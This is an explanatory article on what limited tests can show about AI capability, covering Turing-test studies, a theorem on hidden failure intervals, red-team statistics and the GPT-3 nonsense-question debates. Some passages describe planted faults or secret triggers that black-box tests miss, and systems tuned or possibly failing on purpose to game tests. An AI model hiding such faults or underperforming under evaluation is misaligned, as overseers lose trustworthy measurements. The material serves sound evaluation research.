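# Inferring general capability from a few tests in AI evaluation

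## The argument from a short test to a broad ability

AI evaluation measures what artificial intelligence systems can do, how reliably they do it and whether they could cause harm. Most of it works by sampling. An evaluator gives a system some questions, programming jobs or conversations, scores the results, and draws a conclusion about a far larger set of tasks that the system was never given. The tests often form a benchmark, a fixed set of items with a scoring rule. Companies use the conclusions when deciding whether to release a model, and governments use them to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

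A claim about capability always goes beyond the test results that support it. For example, a system might score 90 percent on two hundred law questions, and an evaluator might conclude that it can answer law questions. That conclusion is about a capability, meaning what the system can do across a whole task family under stated conditions, but the score only shows how it did on those two hundred questions on one occasion. The task family is the full set of tasks that the claim covers, and the tests are usually a tiny part of it. A claim of general capability goes further, to ability across a wide range of task families. With people, inferring the whole from the part is usually safe enough that nobody notices the step, but with AI systems the inference sometimes holds and sometimes fails.

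### Dennett's great city

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended inferring a broad ability from a short test when the test is conversation. He was discussing the game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person. Philosophers had argued for decades over whether such a machine would really think, which exasperated Dennett. *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), a notice posted to an AI mailing list, quotes his view that Turing designed the test as "nothing more than a philosophical conversation-stopper", hard enough to satisfy the strictest sceptic.

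Dennett (1985), in *Can Machines Think?*, used a mock test for great cities to show why the hurdle was so high. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat *quenelles de brochet à la Nantua* (pike dumplings in a crayfish sauce) for lunch.

A restaurant that can serve pike dumplings on any ordinary weekday needs a trained cook, a supplier and a steady stream of fussy customers with money. An orchestra needs dozens of professional musicians, a hall, and thousands of people who will pay to attend. A city that has all this almost certainly has good bookshops, several theatres and a serious hospital too, so a visitor can skip checking for them. Pike dumplings don't make a city great, but these few signs are informative because each is expensive, and a city that can afford them is usually big and rich enough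 to have everything else as well.

Dennett also saw how a town could game his test. If the Chamber of Commerce of Great Falls, Montana, wanted the town on his list of great cities, it could hire some musicians, a few basketball players and a quenelle cook, and rent a cheap Rembrandt. Great Falls would pass without becoming any greater. Being a great city is the easiest way to pass only until a town learns what the test checks for, because it can then pay for those things directly.

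Dennett thought conversation has no fixed list of requirements for a machine to prepare for, because the interrogator can ask about anything. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which a committee denies a group a parade permit because "they" feared violence. Here "they" refers to the committee, but replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes it refer to the group. Grammar doesn't settle which is meant, so a reader needs to know something about committees, parades and politics. A machine that handles such sentences on any topic an interrogator raises must have a great deal of that knowledge. Dennett therefore assumed that nothing could pass Turing's test without being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things, which he called the quick-probe assumption.

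The same reasoning applies well beyond Turing's game. A quick-probe inference is any conclusion, from a short sample of performance, that a system has a broad ability. Its form is simple:

1. The system did well on a short set of tests.
2. Almost nothing could do well on those tests without also being able to do most of a much larger range of tasks.
3. So the system can probably do most of that larger range.

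The first line is an observation, and a good test makes it hard to dispute. *Turing's Brainchild*, Dennett's later introduction to Turing's paper, compares such a test to the net on a basketball hoop, which turns a delicate judgment into a plain result. The argument depends mainly on the second line, an empirical claim about what sorts of things exist or are likely to get built, which can be true one year and false the next. It was presumably true of great cities, but it could become false if chambers of commerce learned of the test and set out to pass it.

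The strength of the test also depends on how hard the interrogator tries. Firschein summarizes Dennett as concluding that the unrestricted test is plenty strong "if well used" and that weakened versions are common.

One way to simplify a Turing test is to shorten the questioning. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave interrogators five minutes to question a person and a machine side by side, and analysed 1,023 games with a median of eight messages each. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 percent of its games when its instructions described a persona to play, an introverted young person who uses slang. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, set no time limit. Their interrogators took about 14 minutes on average and correctly identified the machine in 36 of 37 games. The extra time may not explain the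 difference, because the machine was an older model, GPT-4-Turbo, with a different prompt, and duration had no significant effect on accuracy within the untimed games. A fifteen-minute rerun by Jones and Bergen, which Temtsin and colleagues describe, allows a closer comparison. Meta's LLaMA-3.1, playing a persona to participants from the same recruiting site, passed for the human in about 65 percent of the five-minute games and 56 percent of the fifteen-minute ones. Longer questioning therefore probably helps, but by much less than the two headline results suggest.

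The questions people asked may matter as much. Dennett had a searching examination in mind, but Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61 percent of the five-minute games and questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre to see what would happen or typed a standard trick for derailing a chatbot, but few tried either.

### Four conclusions from a sample

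Evaluators use samples to argue that an ability is present, absent, broad, or dangerous. Evidence that settles one of these claims may give almost no support to another.

Showing that a system has a specific ability takes the least evidence. If a system proves a hard theorem, it can prove that theorem, and the remaining doubts concern luck and copying. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, illustrates luck with the old image of monkeys at typewriters, whose random keystrokes could, with absurdly small probability, spell out sensible replies to every question. Repeating the test deals with that problem. Sloppy trials are a more practical worry. In 2014 the organisers of a competition announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed Turing's test after it fooled 33 percent of the judges. The trial was too small to generalise from, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia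 of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, and a program called PC Therapist had fooled half of its judges in 1991.

It is harder to show that a system lacks an ability, because a failure can come from the way it was tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie. It would fail Turing's game as soon as it was asked whether it was a machine, whatever else it could do. Real cases depend on elicitation, which covers the prompting, tools, attempts and computing budget that an evaluator uses to bring out a system's best performance. GPT-4.5 passed for human in 73 percent of its games when its instructions included a persona, but in only 36 percent when they didn't. An evaluator who had tried only the prompt without the persona would have wrongly reported that the model could not pass for human.

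An evaluator who calls an ability broad needs line 2 of the argument above, which requires some reason to think that a system that succeeds on these tasks will also succeed on others. Repeating the same tasks cannot provide that reason.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm, such as help with weapons or hacking. To conclude that a system has one, an evaluator must connect test tasks to events outside the test. Even if a model answers virology exam questions perfectly, a novice with those answers might not be able to make anything in a laboratory. Concluding that a system has a dangerous capability is called ruling it in, and concluding that the system lacks it is called ruling it out. Ruling out is harder because evaluators must account for hidden ability and cover every route to the harm, including ones they never thought of. Wrongly ruling out a capability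 is also more serious than a false alarm, because it puts a dangerous system into use, whereas a false alarm may delay a product.

### Why short tests work on people

Employers and universities routinely rely on short tests. A driving examiner watches someone for well under an hour, then licenses them to drive for decades, including in snow, on motorways and with noisy children in the car.

A short test can indicate a person's broad ability because human abilities are correlated. Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a vocabulary score gives some information about arithmetic ability. This is partly because different abilities have common causes, such as health and schooling, and partly because people learn some skills before others. Somebody who can integrate a function learned to add first,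 so an examiner who has seen them integrate doesn't need to check their addition.

These correlations are loose even among people, and some brilliant mathematicians can't spell. An examiner can use them to judge the next candidate because that candidate comes from the population in which they held. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, and a test can have it for one group and lack it for another. A language model learned its abilities from an enormous quantity of text, without following the order of a school curriculum. Models' scores may well correlate too, but only data on models can establish that. Some researchers do find a general factor among AI models, a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the correlation among scores on different tests.

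### Three conditions for the inference

Whether line 2 is true of a machine depends mainly on three conditions. One is that nobody prepared the candidate for these particular tests, and Great Falls violated that condition.

An illustration from the debate over Turing's test shows how inferring a broad ability from a short test can fail. A school inspector visits a class of fourteen-year-olds, who compare the factions of the French Revolution, answer questions on prime numbers impressively fast, and play passable Mozart. The inspector is about to commend their all-round education when he learns that the principal knew which questions were coming, because he always asks much the same ones. For three years the school has taught only eighteenth-century France, number theory and Mozart operas. The pupils do know these subjects, but the inspector can no longer infer anything about their geography,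 which the visit was also meant to check.

Passing a test is stronger evidence of broad ability when nobody has prepared for it. If a system built to track rats across a city happened to pass Turing's test, that would be very strong evidence, because nobody had designed it to pass. The programs that entered the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest, were at the other extreme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their makers designed them solely to win the small prize for the year's best entrant. Preparation can also influence the judges. Goostman's developers gave it the character of a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which Temtsin and colleagues suggest may have made judges more forgiving of its gaps.

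Even if a system has not been prepared for a test, its result predicts performance on other tasks only if they require the same underlying skills. In the city example, wealth and population support both the orchestra and the hospital. In conversation, the shared requirement is knowledge of the world. A machine may reach the right answer by a method that people don't use, in which case its success predicts success only on other tasks that the same method can solve. Whether tasks share skills is the hardest condition to check from outside, since two systems can get identical scores in quite different ways.

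Finally, the claim must state which family of tasks it covers. Shieber discusses an imaginary machine, proposed by the philosopher Ned Block, that stores a sensible reply to every possible message in every possible conversation of up to an hour. Nobody could build it, because the storage needed grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. The machine would have the whole ability if the task family were "typed conversations of up to one hour", but not if it were "conversation", because it has no replies stored for anything after the first hour. A claim such as "good at medicine" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean answering exam questions or working a night shift on a hospital ward.

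Once an evaluator has stated the family, there is one way to lean less on shared skills, and that is to draw the tests from it at random. Shieber compares this to throwing darts blindly at a black board with a red patch. If three-quarters of a hundred darts land in the red, the patch very probably covers more than half the board, and the thrower needs no theory of why the paint is where it is. Now put a system's correct answers in place of the red patch. Suppose it can in fact handle less than half of some set of questions, and an evaluator draws *k* of them at random. The probability that it gets more than three-quarters right is at most about

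*e*<sup>−*k*/16</sup>

which is roughly 1 in 500 for a hundred questions and 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for a thousand.

Those odds are very good, but they apply only to the set from which the questions were drawn, and only if every question was equally likely to be chosen. Nobody has a list of all possible conversations, or of all the software jobs an office will need next year, so in practice evaluators choose tasks that are convenient to write and score. The formal conditions under which finite tests can certify an ability are correspondingly strict. Even a perfect random sample only estimates the proportion of tasks a system would fail. It doesn't identify all of those tasks, which may be the ones that matter.

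### Consultants at the jagged frontier

Tasks that look alike to an expert can have little in common for a machine. An experiment from 2023 showed this with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, though the technology it used is now outdated. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the study. Senior staff at the firm helped design the tasks to resemble the consultants' daily work, and the firm uses some forms of them as quick tests to screen job applicants.

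Each consultant first did a similar task without AI, as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned people to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4 (the most capable model available at the time), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One arm of the experiment gave 385 people 18 tasks in developing a new product, from brainstorming to persuasive writing. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more tasks and worked 25.1 percent faster than those without AI. The average quality score was 4.38 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4 alone, and 5.86 with GPT-4 and the introduction.

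The 373 people in the other arm had to solve a business problem using figures and interviews. To a consultant, this was the same sort of work. Of those working without AI, 84 percent got it right, compared with 71 percent of those using GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who used GPT-4 after an introduction to prompting.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two kinds of task a jagged frontier. By extension, a system has a jagged profile if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unlike the human one, with expert performance on some tasks and failures on others that people find easy. The experiment is indirect evidence for such a profile because it measured people using a model, not the model alone. The designers also picked the business problem because they expected GPT-4 to do badly on it, and one hand-picked task can show that a gap exists but not how common such gaps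 are. Researchers have since tried to measure unevenness with an index of jaggedness.

On the business problem, ratings for coherence rose from 5.86 without AI to 6.90 with GPT-4 and 7.33 with GPT-4 plus the introduction, while correctness fell in the same order. This is a problem for anyone judging by samples, because a manager who had learned from experience that a well-argued memo usually comes from someone who got the sums right would have put the most trust in the least correct group.

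## A mathematical result on what finite tests can certify

Experienced consultants misjudged which tasks go together for a machine, so evaluators have reason to want a guarantee that doesn't depend on anyone's sense of how a system works. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) works out when such a guarantee is possible. It treats the system as a black box, which means an evaluator can query it and score its responses but can't retrain it or look inside.

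In their theory, a capability is any quantity computable from a model's results on every task in a task family, such as its average score on each task or its score on the worst one. The evaluator sends the model a finite number of queries, possibly choosing each based on earlier answers, and estimates the quantity from the results. A test is good enough if, for every model the evaluator might test, the estimate is within *ε* of the true value with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

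The words "whichever model" make this a strict standard, because Wu and colleagues require a test to work on every system in a stated class, including systems that go wrong in ways no designer intended. A driving test only has to work on people, who are a narrow class of candidates. Whether a test can meet the stricter standard depends on the quantity being certified. Averages are fairly easy to certify, but perfect performance usually can't be certified.

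### Average performance in many environments

Suppose a company wants to sell a model to hospitals, law firms and schools, and needs to know the model's error rate in each. Wu and colleagues represent each setting as a probability distribution over questions, which they call an environment. They prove that if *m* environments have nothing in common, estimating all the error rates can take on the order of *m*/*ε*² queries.

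The proof uses environments that each contain one question. For each question, a separate coin toss decides whether the model errs slightly more or slightly less than half the time. Finding out which takes about 1/*ε*² repetitions, because the two error rates are so close. The evaluator then has to start again on the next question, because the answers so far give no information about it.

The evaluator needs fewer tests when environments overlap. A question about drug doses may come up in a hospital, a nursing school and a malpractice case, so one answer can count towards all three error rates. The evaluator draws questions from a shared pool and weights the results for each environment. If a question is twice as common in hospitals as in the pool, its result counts double towards the hospital error rate, and if it never comes up in hospitals, its weight is zero. The weighted estimates are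 right on average, but large weights make them noisy because a handful of questions can then determine the result.

The χ²-radius, written *V*, measures how much of this noise the evaluator cannot avoid. A weight of 1 means that a question is as common in the environment as in the pool. An environment's score is the squared difference between each question's weight and 1, averaged over the pool. The environment that the pool represents worst has the highest score, and *V* is that score when the evaluator has chosen the pool that makes it as low as possible. If all the environments are identical, *V* is 0. If each of them draws evenly from some half of a shared pool, every weight is 0 or 2, and *V* is at most 1. For *m* environments with no questions in common, *V* is *m* − 1.

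With this method, the number of queries needed to get every error rate within *ε* is, up to a constant factor,

(1 + *V*) × log(*m*/*δ*) / *ε*²

With 100 unrelated environments, a margin of five percentage points (*ε* = 0.05) and a 5 percent chance of missing that margin in at least one environment (*δ* = 0.05), *m*/*ε*² is 100/0.0025, or 40,000. If the environments overlap enough that *V* = 1, the formula gives 2 × ln(2,000)/0.0025, or about 6,000. Both figures leave out the constants, so a real test would probably need several times as many queries. More importantly, the first figure grows much faster as environments are added. With 10,000 environments and the same *V*, the 40,000 becomes 4 million, while the 6,000 rises only to about 9,800.

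All of this saving comes from overlap among the questions. The proof does not assume that a model good at law will be good at medicine, which a quick-probe inference would need. To calculate the weights, the evaluator must also know how common each question is in each environment. Wu and colleagues assume the evaluator knows this, but a company launching a new product can only estimate it from earlier customers.

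### The hidden interval

Average performance is the wrong thing to measure for some claims. Someone who says a calculator can add means that it gets every sum right, and a safety engineer may want a guarantee that covers every prompt. Wu and colleagues prove that for a huge family of rule-governed tasks, no black-box test of practical size can certify near-perfect performance in general.

Addition gives a concrete case. There are 2<sup>40</sup> ways, about 1.1 trillion, to pick two whole numbers that are each below 1,048,576. Suppose an evaluator can afford a million queries and wants to estimate how many of these sums a model gets wrong. Number the pairs in order, and imagine two models. One adds perfectly. The other does too, except on a single unbroken run of 274,877 pairs, which starts at a random place in the list. A fair coin decides which model the evaluator gets. The proof then goes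 as follows:

1. As long as every answer is right, the evaluator has no clue which model it is, and so asks the same questions in either case. The million questions that it would put to the perfect model are therefore settled in advance, even if its strategy is to adapt to mistakes.
2. The chance that a random run of 274,877 pairs contains any of those questions is at most about 1,000,000 × 274,877 / 2<sup>40</sup>, which is one quarter.
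3. So at least three times in four, the faulty model would get through the whole test without a mistake, and the evaluator would have to give the same estimate for both models.
4. No estimate is within 137,438 of both 0 and 274,877, so it must miss by more than that for at least one of them.
5. Each model was equally likely, so the evaluator misses by that much with probability at least ¾ × ½, or 3/8.

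Therefore, no test can come within 137,438 of the true count two-thirds of the time for every model. Choosing the questions at random doesn't help, because a randomised strategy is a mixture of fixed strategies, each of which fails. In general, for inputs of *n* binary digits, *T* queries cannot reliably estimate the number of failures to within *M* if *T* × (2*M* + 1) is at most a quarter of 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

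The faulty adder is simple. It could add correctly except when the first number is 731,204 and the second lies between 500,000 and 774,876. A small circuit can check for that with two comparisons, and two 40-digit binary numbers can record where the run of errors begins and ends. A million answers contain far more information than those two numbers, but they still probably don't reveal the fault. Wu and colleagues proved their theorem for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, and expect something similar to hold for neural networks.

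The theorem is easy to overstate, because a million correct answers to randomly chosen sums are still excellent evidence that failures are rare. They can't show that there are none, or only a few. But a model that gets 275,000 sums wrong out of 1.1 trillion fails on about one in four million, and a person using it for household accounts would almost certainly never see a mistake.

For many purposes a fault this rare hardly matters, but it does when somebody else chooses the inputs. The one-in-four-million rate applies to random testing, and a programmer who planted the fault or an attacker who found it could trigger it every time. The theorem applies only to evaluators who can't look inside the circuit. An evaluator who could inspect it would have a better chance of finding the fault, since the two comparisons are there to find.

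### When twenty tests are enough

Knowing what kind of model is being tested can reverse the result. A parity function outputs whether the number of 1s at certain positions in a string of 0s and 1s is odd. Suppose the evaluator knows that a model computes some parity function and wants to check that it is the right one.

If the model uses the wrong set of positions, at least one position affects the output of either its function or the correct one, but not both. Flipping the digit there changes one function's output and leaves the other's the same, so the functions agree on exactly one of the two strings. All possible strings can be paired this way, so a wrong parity function is wrong on exactly half of them. Each random test has an even chance of exposing it, and its chance of passing 20 tests is less than one in a million.

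Wu and colleagues give parity functions as an example of a structured class where simple random sampling is enough. Dennett's assumption that nothing could pass a short test without the wider ability is very nearly a theorem within that class, because a parity function, unlike the faulty adder, can't be slightly wrong. Evaluators have no comparable guarantee about language models, which are often slightly wrong.

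### Limiting the size of the machine

Shieber also restricted the candidates, in his case by size. To exclude Ned Block's machine, which stores its replies, he calculated how long a conversation must be for such a machine to be too large to exist.

He started with the smallest volume that physics might allow for storing one bit and calculated how many would fit in the observable universe. Rounding up generously gave 10<sup>200</sup> bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of possible messages. At about 670 characters, the number of possible messages exceeds the number of bits the universe could store. That is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could store 10<sup>1200</sup> bits, the length would only rise to about 4,000 characters.

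Shieber combined this with his dartboard argument that if a machine does well on a large random sample of conversations, it can almost certainly handle at least half of all conversations of that length. A table of replies to half of them would not fit in the universe, so the machine must produce its replies in some more compact way. The same arithmetic gives a much shorter test for a real computer. A terabyte is about 8 trillion bits, and there are more possible messages than that at a length of 43 characters, or about nine words.

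The hidden interval is consistent with Shieber's argument, which allows a machine that passes to make some mistakes. Wu and colleagues showed that a very small machine can pass a million tests with hundreds of thousands of failures still hidden. In Shieber's example, a machine has a general capacity if it performs correctly on more than half of all possible inputs. The faulty adder does so on more than 99.9999 percent, so it should pass. Shieber limited the machine's size to make passing informative by ruling out memorisation, and the faulty adder hasn't memorised any sums.

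So the theorem doesn't affect Shieber's conclusion. It would only be a problem if "general capacity" meant replying sensibly to every conceivable message, a standard people don't meet either.

The random sample is a weaker part of his argument. A table of answers to a published benchmark fits on a phone, so limiting the machine's size excludes memorisation only if the evaluator draws fresh questions the builder couldn't foresee. Shieber pointed out that an outsider can't check this from a transcript, because a judge who keeps to topics the machine handles well produces a transcript that looks like one from a fair test. He also described a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once by forwarding each judge's messages to the other. Both judges have a sensible conversation, though the program stores almost nothing.

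### What a clean record leaves open

An evaluator who finds no failures at all still has to decide how much that is worth. Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of its uses, and the evaluator tests *n* uses drawn at random. The chance that all of them go well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is large, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck, so the evaluator can look for the value of *p* at which the chance drops to 5 percent:

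(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* random tests without a failure. Medical researchers use the rule for trials in which no patient had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that they need it because seeing no cases doesn't show that a treatment never causes the side effect.

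Three hundred tests without a failure give an upper limit of 1 percent on the failure rate. If people use the model ten million times, that limit allows up to 100,000 failures. The true number could be far smaller, or zero, but the tests can't distinguish these possibilities. To lower the limit to one failure in ten million uses, the evaluator would need 30 million tests without a failure.

Companies base safety claims on samples. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic explains that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that somebody built. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated what a clean result on such a set can prove. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. If a model produces no harmful responses to them,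 the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57 percent, or one in 174.

That is good evidence against common failures. A model that misbehaved on one prompt in 100 would have only a 0.5 percent chance of a clean run. But the chance would be 59 percent for a model that misbehaved on one prompt in 1,000, and 95 percent for one that misbehaved on one in 10,000. Kaur calculates that keeping the chance of a clean run below 5 percent at the one-in-1,000 rate would take about 3,000 prompts, more than any of the eight test sets in the audit contained.

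Even these figures assume that the prompts are independent. Test writers often produce many versions of one template, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. If the 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, the standard correction would make them equivalent to about 150 independent prompts, and the upper limit would be roughly 2 percent.

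A more basic problem is that the limit applies only to the kind of prompt the evaluator sampled. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This may matter less than it seems, because the queries came from ordinary users and the test sets are meant to imitate attackers. Checking how well they imitate attackers would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knew of no public one.

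Besides writing more prompts, an evaluator can strengthen the evidence by having a team of attackers try to break the model. Suppose the team can break an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and an acceptably safe one 10 percent of the time. Failing to break a new model is then nine times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. Kaur calculates that about 4,400 fixed prompts without misbehavior would provide as much evidence, if unsafe models misbehaved on one prompt in 1,000 and safe ones half as often. The percentages are illustrative. To find the real ones, an evaluator would have to test the team on models already known to be safe or unsafe, and companies almost never report having done so.

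### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A pass or fail also doesn't show how close the model came to the other result. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a prompt once might comply on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful response, even when that probability was tiny. They then used the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

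The forecast relies on a pattern in extreme values. Write *p* for the probability that a prompt gets a harmful response. In the samples that Jones and colleagues studied, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts tended to multiply −ln *p* for the worst prompt by about the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts gets a harmful response one time in a million, and the worst of 1,000 gets one about one time in 10,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, two-thirds of its earlier value. If the pattern continues, it will fall to 6.1 for 10,000 prompts and 4.1 for 100,000, and the worst prompt in the largest set will get a harmful response about one time in 60. To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extended it.

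They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 percent of the time. Across all their tests of the worst prompt, some of which started from only 100 prompts, the rate was 72 percent. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, because they make a model look safer than it is. This happened in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the probabilities instead of just the highest.

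An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten in either direction is imprecise, but it is much more informative than a clean record alone. The main experiments also used a convenient proxy for harm, the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

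The method assumes that the prompts people send after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Attackers who learn from their failures will break that assumption, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens then. They also never forecast for more than three orders of magnitude more queries than the test used, while popular models receive billions of queries.

Extrapolation also depends on failures shading off gradually, so that a test with no harmful responses still contains some near misses. The faulty adder has no near misses, because its probability of error is zero on every pair of numbers outside the hidden run and one on every pair inside it. If a sample missed the run, all ten of its highest probabilities would be zero, and there would be no trend to extrapolate. A model with a secret trigger phrase could be just as hard to catch.

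## Trick questions for GPT-3 and the inference from failure

One wrong answer refutes a claim that a system is perfect, but people usually want to conclude more than that. They take a silly mistake as a sign that the system doesn't understand the subject, or doesn't understand anything. In 2020, people disputed whether a handful of wrong answers could support that conclusion about GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI.

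GPT-3 was less like a chatbot than its successors. OpenAI trained it to predict what comes next in a lot of internet text, so a user who wanted an answer had to supply opening text, called a prompt, that an answer would naturally follow. The same question could get very different answers depending on the text before it.

### The odd questions of 2020

Kevin Lacker, a software engineer with early access, published *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* in July 2020. He used OpenAI's standard question-and-answer prompt, which contained five sensible factual questions with their answers. GPT-3 did well on ordinary facts, including how many eyes a giraffe has. But it also answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster, that his foot has two eyes, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 wasn't quite able to object to nonsense or admit ignorance, and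 he advised judges in Turing tests to ask some nonsense questions. Many who cited him left out his caveat that his prompt had no examples of nonsense in it and that another user, Nick Cammarata, had already found a prompt that handled such questions.

A month later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review. They gave GPT-3 the openings of short stories to continue. In one, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, can't smell it because you have a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer due in court finds that his trousers are stained, and GPT-3 continued the story by having him wear a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns only correlations between words.

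Marcus and Davis (2020) also published all 157 of their tests, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called these totals "essentially meaningless". OpenAI hadn't given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague ran the tests for them. They had first tried their questions on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game built on a version of GPT-3, and thrown out every question that the game handled sensibly. GPT-3 therefore passed nearly half the tests in a set that they had already filtered for difficulty. The examples prove that GPT-3 made absurd mistakes, but they can't be used to estimate how often it made them.

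### "Yo be real"

Marcus and Davis expected defenders of GPT-3 to reword the questions until it got them right, and they gave an example. When they introduced the juice story by explaining that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, and then offered a choice between the two, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". This is weak evidence of knowledge, since a random guess would be right half the time. Their own objection was that users cannot know in advance which wording will work.

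The argument flared up again in June 2022. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3 had a "mind-boggling hollowness" beneath its surface, because it gave straight answers to questions such as what the world record is for walking across the English Channel. A user of the online forum LessWrong called rictic replied in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*. rictic's prompt told GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" if a question was nonsense. rictic then flipped a coin before each question to decide whether to ask a real one, ran the test once, and reported that GPT-3 reliably told the two kinds apart. (The Channel question wasn't even nonsense. In 2015 a Sudanese refugee had walked nearly all the way across, through the tunnel.)

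Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He allowed a third reply, "I don't know", added three worked examples to the prompt, and published every question he tried with it. GPT-3 gave seven actual answers, five of them right. But it replied "yo be real" to three meaningful questions, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. It also replied "I don't know" to many easy questions, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis judged that GPT-3 was sorting the questions better than chance but not reliably, and noted that his sample was very small.

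Some of the comments under rictic's post fit his suspicion. One person asked GPT-3 to multiply a long decimal by six and subtract another number, a meaningful calculation that hardly anybody would ask about, and GPT-3 replied "yo be real". Gwern Branwen, a writer who had experimented with GPT-3 since its release, reran another commenter's questions with a setting that generates 20 answers and keeps the one the model gives the highest probability. This fixed several bad answers but spoiled a good one. GPT-3 had correctly answered that ten elephants don't fit in a Tesla, but with the new setting it replied "yo be real".

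Another commenter argued that warning GPT-3 about nonsense makes the task far easier. Suppose that without a warning, GPT-3 assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that a question is nonsense, because people rarely ask such things. To raise that to 80 percent, it needs evidence that is about 40,000 times as likely to appear in a nonsense question as in a sensible one. If a warning raises the starting chance to 1 in 3, the evidence only has to be 8 times as likely. A simple cue might be enough, such as how seldom "Obama" and "prime number" occur together.

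The new prompt showed that GPT-3 could tell some nonsense from sense, which Lacker's results had seemed to rule out. It didn't show that GPT-3 would notice nonsense unprompted, as a person would, which is what Hofstadter and Bender had tested.

Retesting old questions on newer models could also mislead. The blogger Scott Alexander took six of the failures from the 2020 article and ran them on the 2022 version of GPT-3, which answered four correctly, one questionably and one incorrectly. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that someone who retests only failures can find improvement but never decline. Chance can also produce apparent improvement, since if every answer were a coin toss, the newer model would get three of the six right on average without being any better.

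Davis and Marcus reran the whole set, trimmed to 80 examples, and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate was 50 percent, up from 45 percent in 2020, and the remaining mistakes were less bizarre. But GPT-3 got at least one question wrong that it had answered correctly in 2020. Asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, it had answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. The small overall rise is hard to interpret because Marcus and Davis had chosen the questions because a relative of the older model got them wrong, and a different model might do better on them for that reason alone.

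Publishing a question can also make it less useful as a test. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) raised the suspicion that OpenAI's contractors were correcting GPT-3's well-known mistakes by hand. OpenAI had disclosed that about 40 contractors labelled data for further training, but this does not show that they corrected answers to particular questions. If they did, GPT-3's later success on those questions would be weak evidence of general capability.

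### Gwern's principle

Gwern had stated the defence of GPT-3 as a general rule in July 2020: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence" (Gwern, 2020). He reported that when GPT-3 "failed" him, he nearly always found a prompt and settings that worked. His essay *GPT 3* argues that what matters is whether any prompt works. He compares careless testers to a psychologist giving an IQ test to a child who dislikes them, since the child can easily fail on purpose but is unlikely to ace the test by accident. Surveys have a similar problem. Around 4 percent of people will agree that lizard people rule the earth, but nobody concludes from this that they can't think.

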